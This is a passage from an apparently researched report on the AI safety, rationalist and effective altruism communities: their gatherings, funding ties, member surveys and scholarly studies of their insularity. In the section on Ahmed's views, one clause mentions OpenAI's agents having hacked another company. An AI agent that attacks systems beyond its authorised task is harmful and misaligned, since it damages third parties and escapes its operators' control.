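A session about Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman, persuaded nomagicpill to give $500 to his campaign. This is the only payment in these guests' accounts with a stated amount, and it went from an ordinary attendee to a politician, with no patron involved.

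According to nomagicpill, who admires the festival, it also convinced many guests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, was coming. This happened "by force through conversations and osmosis", although AI's steady progress since the previous festival had helped. By this account, the company people keep at the festival changes their opinions about AI without anyone paying them, but three days of good arguments would have the same result. It would help to know whether these guests still believed AGI was coming a few months later, back among friends who had never heard of LessWrong.

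Jobs are probably the most valuable thing on offer. Metz reported that MATS can be a way into AI companies, and that leading researchers at companies such as Anthropic often choose which applicants it takes. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta who spent the summer of 2024 in the programme, told him that gatherings like it are a more important route into AI safety than academia.

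Joseph's testimony supports the structure claim better than any account of a dinner party, because the people who control entry to a career work for the companies. That is not unusual in itself, since professors choose their own doctoral students and law firms hire from among their summer interns. It matters more in AI safety because some of these trainees will have to judge the companies whose staff selected them. The testimony does not show whether they judge those companies more leniently as a result.

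It also doesn't show how much MATS adds. Applicants who impress a researcher at Anthropic probably have good prospects anyway, and Joseph had been interested in the subject since she was 14, when she began reading Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. One could measure the programme's effect by comparing the careers of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed out.

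For some members, work and home overlap too. The first international EA summit met in 2013 in an Oakland group house that was also the live-in headquarters of a start-up, Leverage Research. Ten years later Bloomberg described people in the same circles who lived, worked and invested together. Someone whose housemate is also an investor or a colleague has a lot to lose from a quarrel, and so has a reason to be tactful that wouldn't show up in grant records.

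### How DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel

Several people have told the story of one introduction because its consequences were so large. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a background in neuroscience, gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article for The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation. He was starting an AI company, DeepMind, with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and the talk was a pretext for getting a minute with Thiel, who funded the conference.

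Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel, according to millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells the story from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Yudkowsky was in a good position to introduce them. The talk archive in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* includes a 2009 panel with him and Thiel, and it lists him and Legg as speakers in 2010.

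Chess plays a larger part in Hassabis's account. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), citing the New York Times, reports that he went to a party at Thiel's home knowing that Thiel loved chess. He remarked that the best players understand the particular strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

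Hodson puts Thiel's share of DeepMind's first £2 million at £1.4 million (70%), which is about the same sum at the exchange rates of the time. When Google bought the company in January 2014, for $600 million by Hodson's figure, Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return.

These versions are compatible, but they give the credit to different people. The chess story doesn't mention Yudkowsky, but Sam Altman gave him much of the credit. In a February 2023 tweet, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "helped deepmind get funded" when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Altman had a motive to exaggerate, because Yudkowsky had been warning that companies like Altman's would get everyone killed.

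DeepMind might have found the money anyway, since Hassabis had been preparing for a year and would surely have tried another way of reaching Thiel. But there may have been few substitutes for Thiel himself. *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Mallaby's book, explains that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his opinion, too mainstream. In 2010 a founder who wanted to build AGI needed an investor with unusual tastes, and the summit was an obvious place to look for one.

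A conference with a rich patron, a private party, an introduction by an insider and a very profitable investment are all things that critics of these gatherings describe. But the people involved disagreed about AI, which fits less well with the idea of a circle that looks after its own. Hassabis told The Independent at the summit that he was not a singularitarian because he found the whole thing "a bit Californian", and that dangerous AI was still very far away. Thiel had said the year before that he worried most about the singularity taking too long. Yudkowsky helped them get started even though he feared what the kind of machine they wanted to build would do.

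People tell this story because DeepMind succeeded. Other founders must have approached Thiel at parties and got no investment, but nobody writes histories of their companies. The case shows that an introduction at one of these events can change the course of an industry, but not how often introductions lead to anything.

### The dispute over Manifest 2024

In June 2024 the Guardian published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston that made two charges about Lighthaven. The first, which would have to be checked against financial records, was that money from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX had helped Lightcone buy the venue. The second was that conferences there, including Manifest, had given a platform to racists and eugenicists. The article named Richard Hanania, a right-wing writer who had published white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s, and Jonathan Anomaly, a former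 professor at Duke and Penn whom it called a eugenicist.

*In Defence of Manifest 2024* (Quillette, 2024), an attendee's reply to the Guardian, lists mistakes in the newspaper's reporting. The Guardian described Manifund as a prediction market, though Manifund makes grants. Habryka said the newspaper also named the wrong owner for the company that holds the property. He denied that FTX money went into the purchase and said he never received the reporters' request for comment. The Guardian took nearly two days to make corrections.

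On the speakers, the attendee argued that Hanania had apologised for his past and now held much more liberal views. Anomaly had written a paper called "Defending Eugenics", but he used "eugenics" to mean voluntary choices such as screening embryos, not forced sterilisation.

The errors about companies, including Manifund, are embarrassing, but they don't mean the reporter was wrong about who spoke at Manifest. The reply about the speakers disputes how to judge them but accepts that both men came, that one had a white-nationalist past and that the other had defended something he called eugenics.

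Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, responded on behalf of the organisers. He had personally invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, choosing people who were notable, had something interesting to share and would enjoy the event. He thought it much more important for a speaker to have something to add than to have an unblemished past, though he called some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful". He said the organisers had worried a couple of months before the event that they had invited too many controversial people. He feared that reasonable guests would stay away, so he looked for others who were "warm, kind and gracious", and he later thought he could have done more of this.

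Two thirds of the featured guests reflected one man's taste, so the speaker list is weak evidence of what the wider community thinks. The organisers' rules excluded people for behaving badly within the community but not for their opinions, so someone who had written offensively about race could be a special guest.

Lightcone replied that it had rented the campus to a paying customer at a profit and did not endorse the guest list. It said it would rent to almost anyone who paid enough, perhaps even to the teams at AI labs who make models more powerful, whose actions it condemned more than almost anyone's.

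Chen also cited the feedback form, on which guests averaged 9.0 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend Manifest to a friend. The form did not cover people who stayed away. One of them, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, replied to Chen that he would normally be very enthusiastic about such an event but did not want to share it with people like Hanania. He admitted that he had misread one of Hanania's essays but still refused to come. A guest who had enjoyed debating Hanania responded that, if it came to a choice, the forecaster should stay at home.

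A pseudonymous attendee had set off much of the argument with a review of Manifest and the two events before it. The reviewer had a great time, found everyone friendly and thought the Guardian's article was flawed, but agreed with its main point. They counted eight special guests at LessOnline and Manifest whom they considered part of the world of eugenics and race science. The reviewer also described attendees who dropped coded remarks to find out whether a stranger shared their interest in these subjects.

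The reviewer used a pseudonym because they did not know whether criticism under their own name would harm their future dealings with rationalists. This is a small piece of direct evidence for the influence claim, because the reviewer had no grant at stake and still worried about the social consequences of speaking. The fear may have been excessive, since many members took the reviewer's side in the long public argument that followed the post.

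Another witness, who is Black, nearly stayed away because of Hanania. They walked past someone asking Hanania why Black people do badly in so many fields, and found it unpleasant. At the same festival, they told a man who ran a similar Twitter account what they disliked about it, and he listened. They preferred a culture that allows such conversations, even though Black people were the subject.

None of this shows how many of the roughly 600 guests were interested in race science. One participant in the online debate guessed more than a tenth, but warned that people are bad at such estimates and suggested surveying the guests.

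### Who is looking

Supporters and critics both describe the guests as clever and friendly, and both say that nobody can avoid the subject of AI for long. Two people who attended different events also noticed the mood darken, so it is unlikely that either was just describing an unusual weekend. Pariser called The Curve "slightly doomy" in 2025, and a year later he sensed dread close to panic beneath the cheerfulness. nomagicpill left LessOnline in 2026 with a stronger sense of foreboding than any earlier event had produced.

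Witnesses disagree about what the scenes mean, and their interpretations depend on their own position. Readers criticised Metz's article from both sides. *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025), from the local site SFist, complained that he had been too kind and had left out the Zizians, a splinter group whose members had been in the news over arrests. It also asked, without giving evidence, whether a rationalist had called in a favour at the Times.

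A week after Cade Metz's article on Lighthaven appeared, ZMD, a member of the community who has also written critically about rationalists, went to see him. *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (ZMD, 2025) records their conversation, in which ZMD calls the article "a little bit worse than I expected". ZMD did not dispute what Metz had reported about the campus or MATS, but objected to his wording, above all "near-religious" as a description of people who had written hundreds of thousands of words of argument. Metz answered that he was writing for laypeople, who needed to understand that nobody yet knew how to build the machines in question. Insiders who know the arguments hear the word as an insult, but it may simply show newcomers how seriously these people take the subject.

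Visitors also tend to remember the strangest things they saw. Metz compared the Tuesday reading group at Lighthaven, which discusses Yudkowsky's essays, to a Bible study. The student newspaper M-A Chronicle reported that the required reading for October 28, 2025 was a guide to rationalist interior decorating. A reporter who attended only that evening could have described it accurately and still given a misleading picture of the group.

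## Surveys: incomes, jobs and political views

Surveys reach thousands of people, including many who have never attended a social event in Berkeley, so they are better evidence than reporting from venues such as Lighthaven on whether ordinary members belong to the technology elite or only mix with it. Most respondents don't belong to it. They are well educated and often work with computers, but few report incomes as high as those of founders and major investors.

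### Who answers

Three surveys cover the overlapping communities. A member who writes as Screwtape runs a volunteer census of LessWrong users. Scott Alexander surveys the readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten (ACX). Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey.

Screwtape relies mostly on people seeing a LessWrong post in December. The 2024 census had 279 respondents, half as many as the year before. Alexander emails his subscribers, which helps explain the 5,975 respondents in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025). Newer rounds exist, but LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of such projects, lists no results for the census that opened in December 2025.

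| | LessWrong census, 2024 | ACX survey, 2025 | EA Survey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 279 | 5,975 | 2,078 |
| Recruitment | Posts on LessWrong and related sites | Email to blog subscribers | Volunteers from the movement |
| Median income | $65,000 | No summary figure | No income question |
| Working or studying in computing | 58%, including 15% in AI | No summary figure | No summary figure |
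| Education | 70% have at least a bachelor's degree | 88% have at least a bachelor's degree | Almost 30% attended a top-25 university |
| Country | 49% in the United States | Almost 75% in six English-speaking countries | No summary figure |
| Politics | 36% liberal, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat, 5% conservative | 65% Democratic, 10% Republican | 70% left-leaning, 12% centre, 7% libertarian, 5% right-leaning |

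The ACX figures for degrees and party come from *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (Screwtape, 2025), which compares the blog's readers with respondents to a long-running survey of American adults. Screwtape warns that AI wrote much of the analysis code and that readers should be suspicious of it. The country figure is from a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten.

The ACX survey has the largest sample, but it is the least specific to the communities this report covers. Only 13% of its respondents said outright that they identified as rationalists, while 44% said "sorta" and 44% said no. The EA Survey probably underrepresents people on the edge of the movement, because its researchers suspect they are less likely to take part. Nobody has a membership list to check any of the samples against.

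### Programmers, mostly

The LessWrong census has the most detail on money. A quarter of those who gave an income earned $20,000 or less, and a quarter earned $140,000 or more. Twelve of 153 (8%) reported more than $300,000, and nobody reported more than $2 million. Eight respondents described themselves as independently wealthy when asked what they did for a living.

For comparison, the Census Bureau's *Median Household Income* puts the American median at $83,730 in 2024, but many households have two earners. The LessWrong median is for individuals, of whom 19% were students and about half lived outside the United States, so an American programmer on the site could earn far more than $65,000 without being unusual there. Only 55% of respondents gave an income, and if the rich were most likely to skip the question, the true median is higher.

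Respondents differ from the general population more in education than in pay. By Screwtape's count, 51% of ACX respondents have a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14% of American adults. The EA Survey's respondents include many graduates of Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard. People with modest salaries can get to know founders through a shared university, which would produce social overlap even without rationalist conferences.

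In the census, 34 of the 268 people who answered (13%) had found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community, and another 6% said it might have been a factor. Like eyewitness accounts of careers that began at events, these answers suggest that the community works as a job market for a minority of its members. They don't show how many of the jobs were at AI companies. The share among all readers is probably lower, because people who take a hundred-question census are likely to be more involved than average.

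Some effective altruists take well-paid jobs in order to give the money away, which is known as "earning to give", so the group might be expected to be richer. In 2024, 15% of respondents to the EA Survey said earning to give was their main career strategy, up from 10% two years earlier. But many of the people who describe themselves this way have ordinary pay. When the survey last asked about donations, in 2020, the median person earning to give had donated $2,000, or less than 5% of their income.

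Charity work in AI safety can pay better than that. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 449* advertised a chief operating officer job at Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors and makes grants in AI safety and nuclear weapons policy. The job paid $220,000 to $330,000 or more and required no background in AI safety. That salary would put someone near the top of the LessWrong sample but not in the technology elite, although the job partly involves working for members of that elite.

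### Salaries and shares

An income survey can miss the difference between a comfortable employee and a very rich one. For example, it might not distinguish between an engineer at an ordinary software company, an employee of a frontier lab who was paid partly in shares, and the founder of an AI company.

| | Yearly salary | Wealth | Loss if AI shares fall by a fifth | Loss in years of salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
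| Engineer | $300,000 | $600,000 in cash and a house | $0 | 0 |
| Lab employee | $300,000 | $600,000 in cash and a house, $10 million in shares | $2 million | About 7 |
| Founder | $100,000 | $1 billion in shares | $200 million | 2,000 |

The engineer and the lab employee have the same salary, and the founder has the lowest of the three. Only the wealth column shows a difference between the engineer and the lab employee. Wealth also matters more for the influence claim, because if both supported a law that halved the value of every AI company, the lab employee would lose $5 million and the engineer would lose nothing directly.

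If the lab employee sells $2 million of shares one year and reports the proceeds as income, they will suddenly appear very rich in a survey. Even then, the public ACX data would show the same income for them as for a billionaire with a large income, because Alexander replaced every income above $1 million with exactly $1 million to protect respondents' privacy. The precaution is sensible, but it removes detail that a study of the very rich would need.

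The surveys may also understate respondents' current wealth, because all three ended by early 2025, more than a year before Anthropic's shares began trading. A respondent who was a well-paid employee then might now have a fortune, without having changed jobs or social circles.

### Why the median misleads

The typical member can be a poor guide to a community's money, as donations show. Rethink Priorities found that respondents to the 2019 EA Survey had given $16.1 million the year before. The median gift was about $684, and 1.3% of the donors gave 57% of the total.

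The pattern was much the same a year later. In Rethink Priorities' *Donations*, the median for 2019 is $528 and the mean is $7,516, with 1.3% of donors giving 60% of the money. If those figures describe the same group of people, the top 1.3% gave an average of

$7,516 × (0.60 / 0.013) ≈ $347,000

each, and everyone else gave an average of about $3,000. Doubling the largest gifts would have left the median at $528.

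With real fortunes, the gap is much larger. Suppose that 1,000 people each earn $65,000 and give away a tenth of it, for a total of $6.5 million a year. If a billionaire joins them, the group's median income barely changes. Yet by giving away 1% of a $1 billion fortune each year, or $10 million, the billionaire could give more than the other 1,000 combined. A charity that depends on this group could lose most of its funding if that one donor left.

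Within the surveys' limits, the finding that most members are not rich is evidence against the claim that these communities are made up of wealthy people, but it has little bearing on the claim that wealthy people influence them. A few fortunes could sustain the AI safety community even if every number in these surveys is correct. The evidence on whether they do is in grant records and ownership.

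### Political views

All three samples lean left, and few respondents like Donald Trump. The share of ACX respondents with a favourable opinion of him rose from 4.3% to 7.4% in a year. Libertarians are much more common in the LessWrong census (28%) than in the EA Survey (7%). Some of that gap may come from the questions, since the census offered a list of ideologies and the EA Survey mainly used a scale from left to right.

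David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 American technology entrepreneurs, along with campaign donors and members of the public, for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). The entrepreneurs favoured redistribution, liberal social policies and openness to the rest of the world, but they were conservative about government regulation of business. That combination was rare among the other groups.

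The researchers also asked whether running a company had made the founders dislike regulation. They surveyed Stanford students and found that computer science majors, most of whom had not yet founded anything, had a similar leaning when compared with biology majors. This suggests that founders hold at least part of this outlook before they become rich. The same distinction applies between selection and funder influence, and here the evidence favours selection.

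A left-leaning rationalist therefore shares a political leaning with the founders in that study, but also with most graduates in Berkeley. The founders were distinctive in being hostile to regulation while supporting redistribution, and the published results of the community surveys don't include comparable questions. The closest is a LessWrong question about whether power should be more dispersed, to which 61% leaned towards yes. Someone could give that answer because they distrust government or because they distrust AI companies. The study also predates the public support that several of the richest technology founders gave Trump in 2024, so its findings about the elite may be out of date.

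Billionaires rarely answer surveys. In *A class for itself?* (2021), Hilke Brockmann, Wiebke Drews and John Torpey instead studied billionaires' public statements. They started with Forbes's list of the 100 richest people in technology, collected tweets from those with verified accounts and added statements from their philanthropic websites. A program counted words and scored their tone, ignoring word order. The billionaires' tweets expressed a more meritocratic view of the world than those of ordinary American Twitter users, and their attitude to democracy was inconsistent.

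The technology billionaires also often promised to make the world a better place, but so did other extremely rich people. This should make critics careful about drawing conclusions from shared language, since a rationalist blogger, a software billionaire and an heir to a supermarket chain may all write about saving humanity. The method also has a weakness, because a billionaire's tweets and foundation website are partly public relations and therefore poor evidence of what the person would say in private.

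Technology employees may be a fairer comparison for ordinary members than founders are. A newer paper, *Let that sink in*, uses the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme to study tech workers' views on economic and cultural policy and their trust in the establishment. Because 58% of LessWrong respondents are in computing, it would be unsurprising if their views matched those of tech workers. Such a match would mean that rationalists think like other programmers, but not necessarily like founders such as Peter Thiel.

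Ordinary ACX readers are divided about the risk from AI. By Screwtape's count, 43% of respondents were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and 35% were not very worried or not worried at all.

### The guests nobody has surveyed

No published survey covers the guests of Bay Area events. The LessWrong index lists more than a hundred posts, and none of the titles mentions a survey of conference attendees. LessWrong readers are a poor substitute for these guests. In the 2024 census, which drew respondents from many countries, 65% had never been to a LessWrong meetup and only 44 people went regularly. The guests at Lighthaven, who can get to Berkeley and often work nearby, could easily be several times richer than the people in these tables.

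The LessWrong census also did not include a question about whether respondents held shares in an AI company. Scott Alexander's published survey highlights report that 28% of his readers owned cryptocurrency, but don't mention AI shares. When a reader suggested adding questions about income and financial security to the EA Survey, its researchers agreed that the answers would be interesting.

The researchers can already track individual respondents from one survey to the next, which would make such questions unusually valuable. After the 2024 results came out, a reader guessed that the share of left-wing respondents had shrunk because leftists had quit over the movement's scandals. The researchers checked by following individuals from the 2022 survey. About 77% of the leftists could not be traced two years later, compared with 73% of the centre-left, so leftists had not disappeared in unusual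 numbers. Of the 228 leftists they did find, 27% had moved to the centre-left, so much of the change seems to have come from people changing their minds.

Researchers could use the same approach to test the influence claim. If they recorded each respondent's employer, any AI shares held and trust in each lab, they could see whether people's opinions of a company became more favourable after joining it or had been favourable all along. Respondents would need strong promises of anonymity, especially the few whose holdings would identify them.

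## Scholarly studies of documents, forums and research papers

Members of the AI safety and rationalist communities write extensively about themselves in public, posting strategy documents, grant decisions and arguments about how to win recruits. Scholars have used this material, along with published research, to study how the communities work. They have mostly found that the communities are insular, meaning that members learn from, work with and fund one another more than they do outsiders.

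### What newcomers hear about effective altruism

In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that EA is presented differently to newcomers than to its core members. In her account, the public hears about malaria nets and giving to the world's poorest people, while leaders and committed members care more about AI, extinction and the far future, and have done so from the beginning.

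Gleiberman watched the movement online for four years without taking part, collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them for this paper. About a quarter (1,197) came from three forums: the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia, a defunct site for utilitarians. The rest included handbooks, tax forms, talks and old versions of websites, from more than 233 organisations and about 90 prominent members. Gleiberman began with a search engine and then followed links, giving priority to posts that were written by leaders, recommended by moderators or about how to present EA. Gleiberman did not interview anyone. The Centre for Effective Altruism coaches members on how to talk to journalists and researchers, so Gleiberman expected the forums to be more candid.

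Toby Ord was already a researcher at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007, and Bostrom helped create its first logo. In 2012, William MacAskill wrote that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, and that arguments about existential risk often convinced them later.

Gleiberman argues that vague language makes that change of mind easier. Newcomers learn that helping people impartially means caring as much about a child in a distant country as about one next door. As they become more involved, they learn that it also means caring as much about people who will live in a million years as about people alive today. Someone who has accepted the principle for distance will find it hard to reject for time. Gleiberman calls this a "credibility bridge", because the trust the movement earned with malaria nets makes recruits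 more willing to accept much stranger conclusions.

In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism depicted its recruitment as a funnel, an idea from marketing. Members of the public who have heard of EA are at the wide end. Followers understand its basic ideas, participants use its research to choose charities, and contributors run local groups or go to conferences. The core, near the narrow end, consists of people who plan their careers around EA, with the leaders at the very centre. The Centre aimed to move as many people as possible towards the core and called those who dropped out "leakage".

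A funnel like this need not involve deception, since a church or a chess club could draw one too. Gleiberman's most damaging quotation is from Jonas Vollmer, who helped run a fundraising charity called Raising for Effective Giving. Vollmer said in 2018 that the charity prioritised the long-term future, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

One effective altruist who discussed the paper gave an innocent explanation for the ambiguity, which is that the idea of doing the most good leads to malaria nets if you think nobody can predictably affect the far future, and to AI safety if you think we can prevent extinction. Gleiberman also quotes a member who joined for the global health charities and took several years to accept the case for the long term, but "never felt duped or bait-and-switched". However, this member stayed, and people who did feel duped probably left.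 Gleiberman notes that many members who resisted the emphasis on AI seem to have drifted away after 2018.

The study has a more serious problem with its definitions. Gleiberman uses "core" for the leaders, funders and most involved members, and "grassroots" for people who think EA is about global poverty. The finding that the core cares about AI is therefore partly true by definition. Gleiberman acknowledges that some deeply involved members know about the emphasis on AI and still work on poverty, but doesn't say how many. A better method would have been to list everyone who worked for an EA organisation in a given year and count how many worked on each cause. The choice of texts skews the finding in the same direction, because posts about how to present EA come disproportionately from people whose job is recruitment. Zachary Robinson also says that global health has received much more of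 the movement's money for many years, which would be odd if poverty were only bait.

Gleiberman, a severe critic of EA, is not a neutral observer either. A companion paper, *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. But Gleiberman does not doubt that EA's members sincerely believe they are doing good. The 2023 paper also rejects the story, often told by journalists, that technology billionaires diverted a poverty movement towards AI, because the founders were working with Bostrom years before Dustin Moskovitz's money arrived. This history helps the movement's defenders, since it is good evidence of selection among the founders. It doesn't settle the matter for members who changed their minds later, when jobs in AI safety were plentiful and mostly paid for by a few donors.

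### Following money through intermediaries

Gleiberman also traced funding from one organisation to the next. This is harder than reading a list of grants, because many EA charities receive money from Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) both directly and through funds that pass it on.

Suppose that a charity receives $400,000 from a foundation, $300,000 from a grantmaking fund and $300,000 from small donors. The foundation seems to supply 40% of the budget. But if two thirds of the fund's own money came from the same foundation, the share is

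($400,000 + ⅔ × $300,000) / $1,000,000 = 60%

An outsider who counted the fund as an independent supporter would underestimate how much the charity depended on one donor. However, the calculation includes only where the money came from, not who decided how to grant it. If the fund's managers often backed projects that the foundation had turned down, 60% would overstate the charity's dependence.

Public documents also have gaps that take persistence to fill. In October 2022 Gleiberman asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to confirm that it had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. The Centre asked why Gleiberman wanted to know and stopped replying after receiving an explanation. Gleiberman got the title deeds from the land registry.

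### AI safety as an epistemic community

An epistemic community is a group whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge, and tend to agree about conclusions and what counts as a good argument. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton applied the term to AI safety, arguing that people from effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions) and the study of existential risk had merged into one such community. A talk summary from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, lists the four sites they examined: forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

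Ahmed explained the method in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The team began in 2022 with grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and looked at who was doing the work. Most of these people had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some were philosophers or physicists. They had read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*.

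Forums and career advice bring people into the AI safety community. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety research on the community's forums. According to Gleiberman, the careers charity 80,000 Hours has put AI at or near the top of its list of problems since 2016. The AI news site Transformer reports in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that newcomers to the AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, must win the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and that a professional job in AI alignment is not enough.

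Forecasts of when AGI will arrive matter because members act on them. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Expecting AGI soon thus weakens the case for peer review, in which outside experts check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Experts who might have pointed out a mistaken forecast are then less likely to see the work.

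Much of the research therefore appears first, or only, on forums and websites. Ahmed told Overthink that members feel such urgency that they build on one another's unreviewed work very quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, defends this practice, saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months and the models will have changed by then. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One reason he heard was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

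Outsiders seldom check the results of alignment research, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone and had no comparison group, so ordinary machine learning papers might do just as badly. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations.

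Prizes let a sponsor choose the question and reward the answers it finds most useful. Gleiberman's history includes an early example from 2011, when Bostrom's institute held a writing contest and the philosopher Nick Beckstead won with an extract from his doctoral work on existential risk. The finished thesis became a founding text of longtermism. Beckstead had been writing about Bostrom's ideas in 2010, so the contest seems to have chosen someone who already shared the institute's outlook and helped make his work better known.

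The four sites are connected, since forecasts create urgency, urgency encourages people to use forums, and forums lead readers to jobs and prizes. But because the study starts from FTX's list of grants, it finds people FTX favoured and would miss a university researcher who worked on AI safety with government money and had never heard of EA. It can therefore show that an epistemic community exists, but not what share of AI safety researchers belong to it.

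The share has probably fallen. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that AI safety has broadened since critics accused it of ideological sameness, and now includes more work on governance and the safety of whole systems. Applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in the three years before Transformer's article, and many of those applicants must have come to the subject after ChatGPT's release.

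Ahmed's view of the danger may also have shaped the account. On the podcast, Ahmed called fears of AI killing everyone speculative and the release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt. "Speculative" was fairer in 2024 than it is now that OpenAI's agents have hacked another company. But a community can hold a correct belief for bad reasons, and how it produces knowledge would deserve study even if all its warnings came true.

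### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, uses joint papers to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. Unlike forum posts, which can show that people share ideas, joint papers show that they worked together. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software or wrongful arrests after a face recognition error. Some of them accuse safety researchers of drawing money and attention away from these harms.

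The measure they rely on most is homophily, here the share of collaborations that stay within one field. Take three safety researchers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and three ethics researchers, Dev, Elif and Femi. Five pairs have written papers together:

- Ana and Ben
- Ben and Chloe
- Chloe and Dev
- Dev and Elif
- Elif and Femi

Four of the five co-author pairs are within a field, so homophily is 80%. By comparison, random pairing would give about 40%, because six of the 15 possible pairs among six people are within a field. Chloe and Dev form a bridge between the two fields. Ana can reach Femi only through them, and if either left research, no chain of co-authors would connect the fields.

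Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that were about safety, and scored each author based on their papers. The network contains the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

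Homophily among these authors was 83.1%. For safety researchers alone, 73.5% of collaborations were within the field, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. These figures imply that out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the fields. Safety researchers therefore fill 111 of the 200 places in those collaborations, or 55.5%. If people had paired up at random, the share within a field would have been about

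0.555² + 0.445² ≈ 51%

The labels exaggerate the separation suggested by the gap between 83% and 51%. In the example we knew everyone's field in advance, but Roytburg and Miller had to infer it from the same papers they used to find collaborations. Suppose Greta publishes one ethics paper alone and then writes two safety papers with Hugo, who works only on safety. Two thirds of her papers are now about safety. If the program sorts her by the field she leans towards, it will count her and Hugo as two safety researchers, even though she was working on ethics before they collaborated.

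The paper describes the 83% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one field, which can't be quite right by its own definitions. Someone who had written only safety papers could never share a paper with someone who had written only ethics papers, so each of the 17 cross-field collaborations must involve an author who has written in both fields. Such authors make up 51% of the network, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate camps. The paper's significance tests don't remove the problem, because they compare the real labels with random ones, which have no connection to the shared papers. Labelling each author in a pair only by the papers they wrote without the other would fix it.

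Roytburg and Miller also found that the links between the fields depend on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected authors. They repeated the count with the safety and ethics labels shuffled at random, and again with the collaborations rearranged but each person's number of co-authors unchanged.

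| Share of cross-field chains that run through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rearranged collaborations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Best-connected 5%, after removing the top 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

Very little of the 58% concentration is specific to the divide between safety and ethics. The same 1% of the network, about 46 people, still accounts for 53% when the labels are assigned at random, because prolific authors connect everyone in a network like this one, including people in the same field. The evidence on distance is somewhat better. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

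The study leaves out forum posts and preprints (papers posted before peer review), where the most insular part of AI safety publishes. A researcher who writes only on LessWrong is therefore missing from the network. This omission probably makes the safety field look better connected than it is, while the labelling problem makes it look less connected, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Are the subjects converging?

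Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. Researchers in both fields worried about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Text-similarity scores showed the two sets of papers growing more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers were moving closer to ethics papers.

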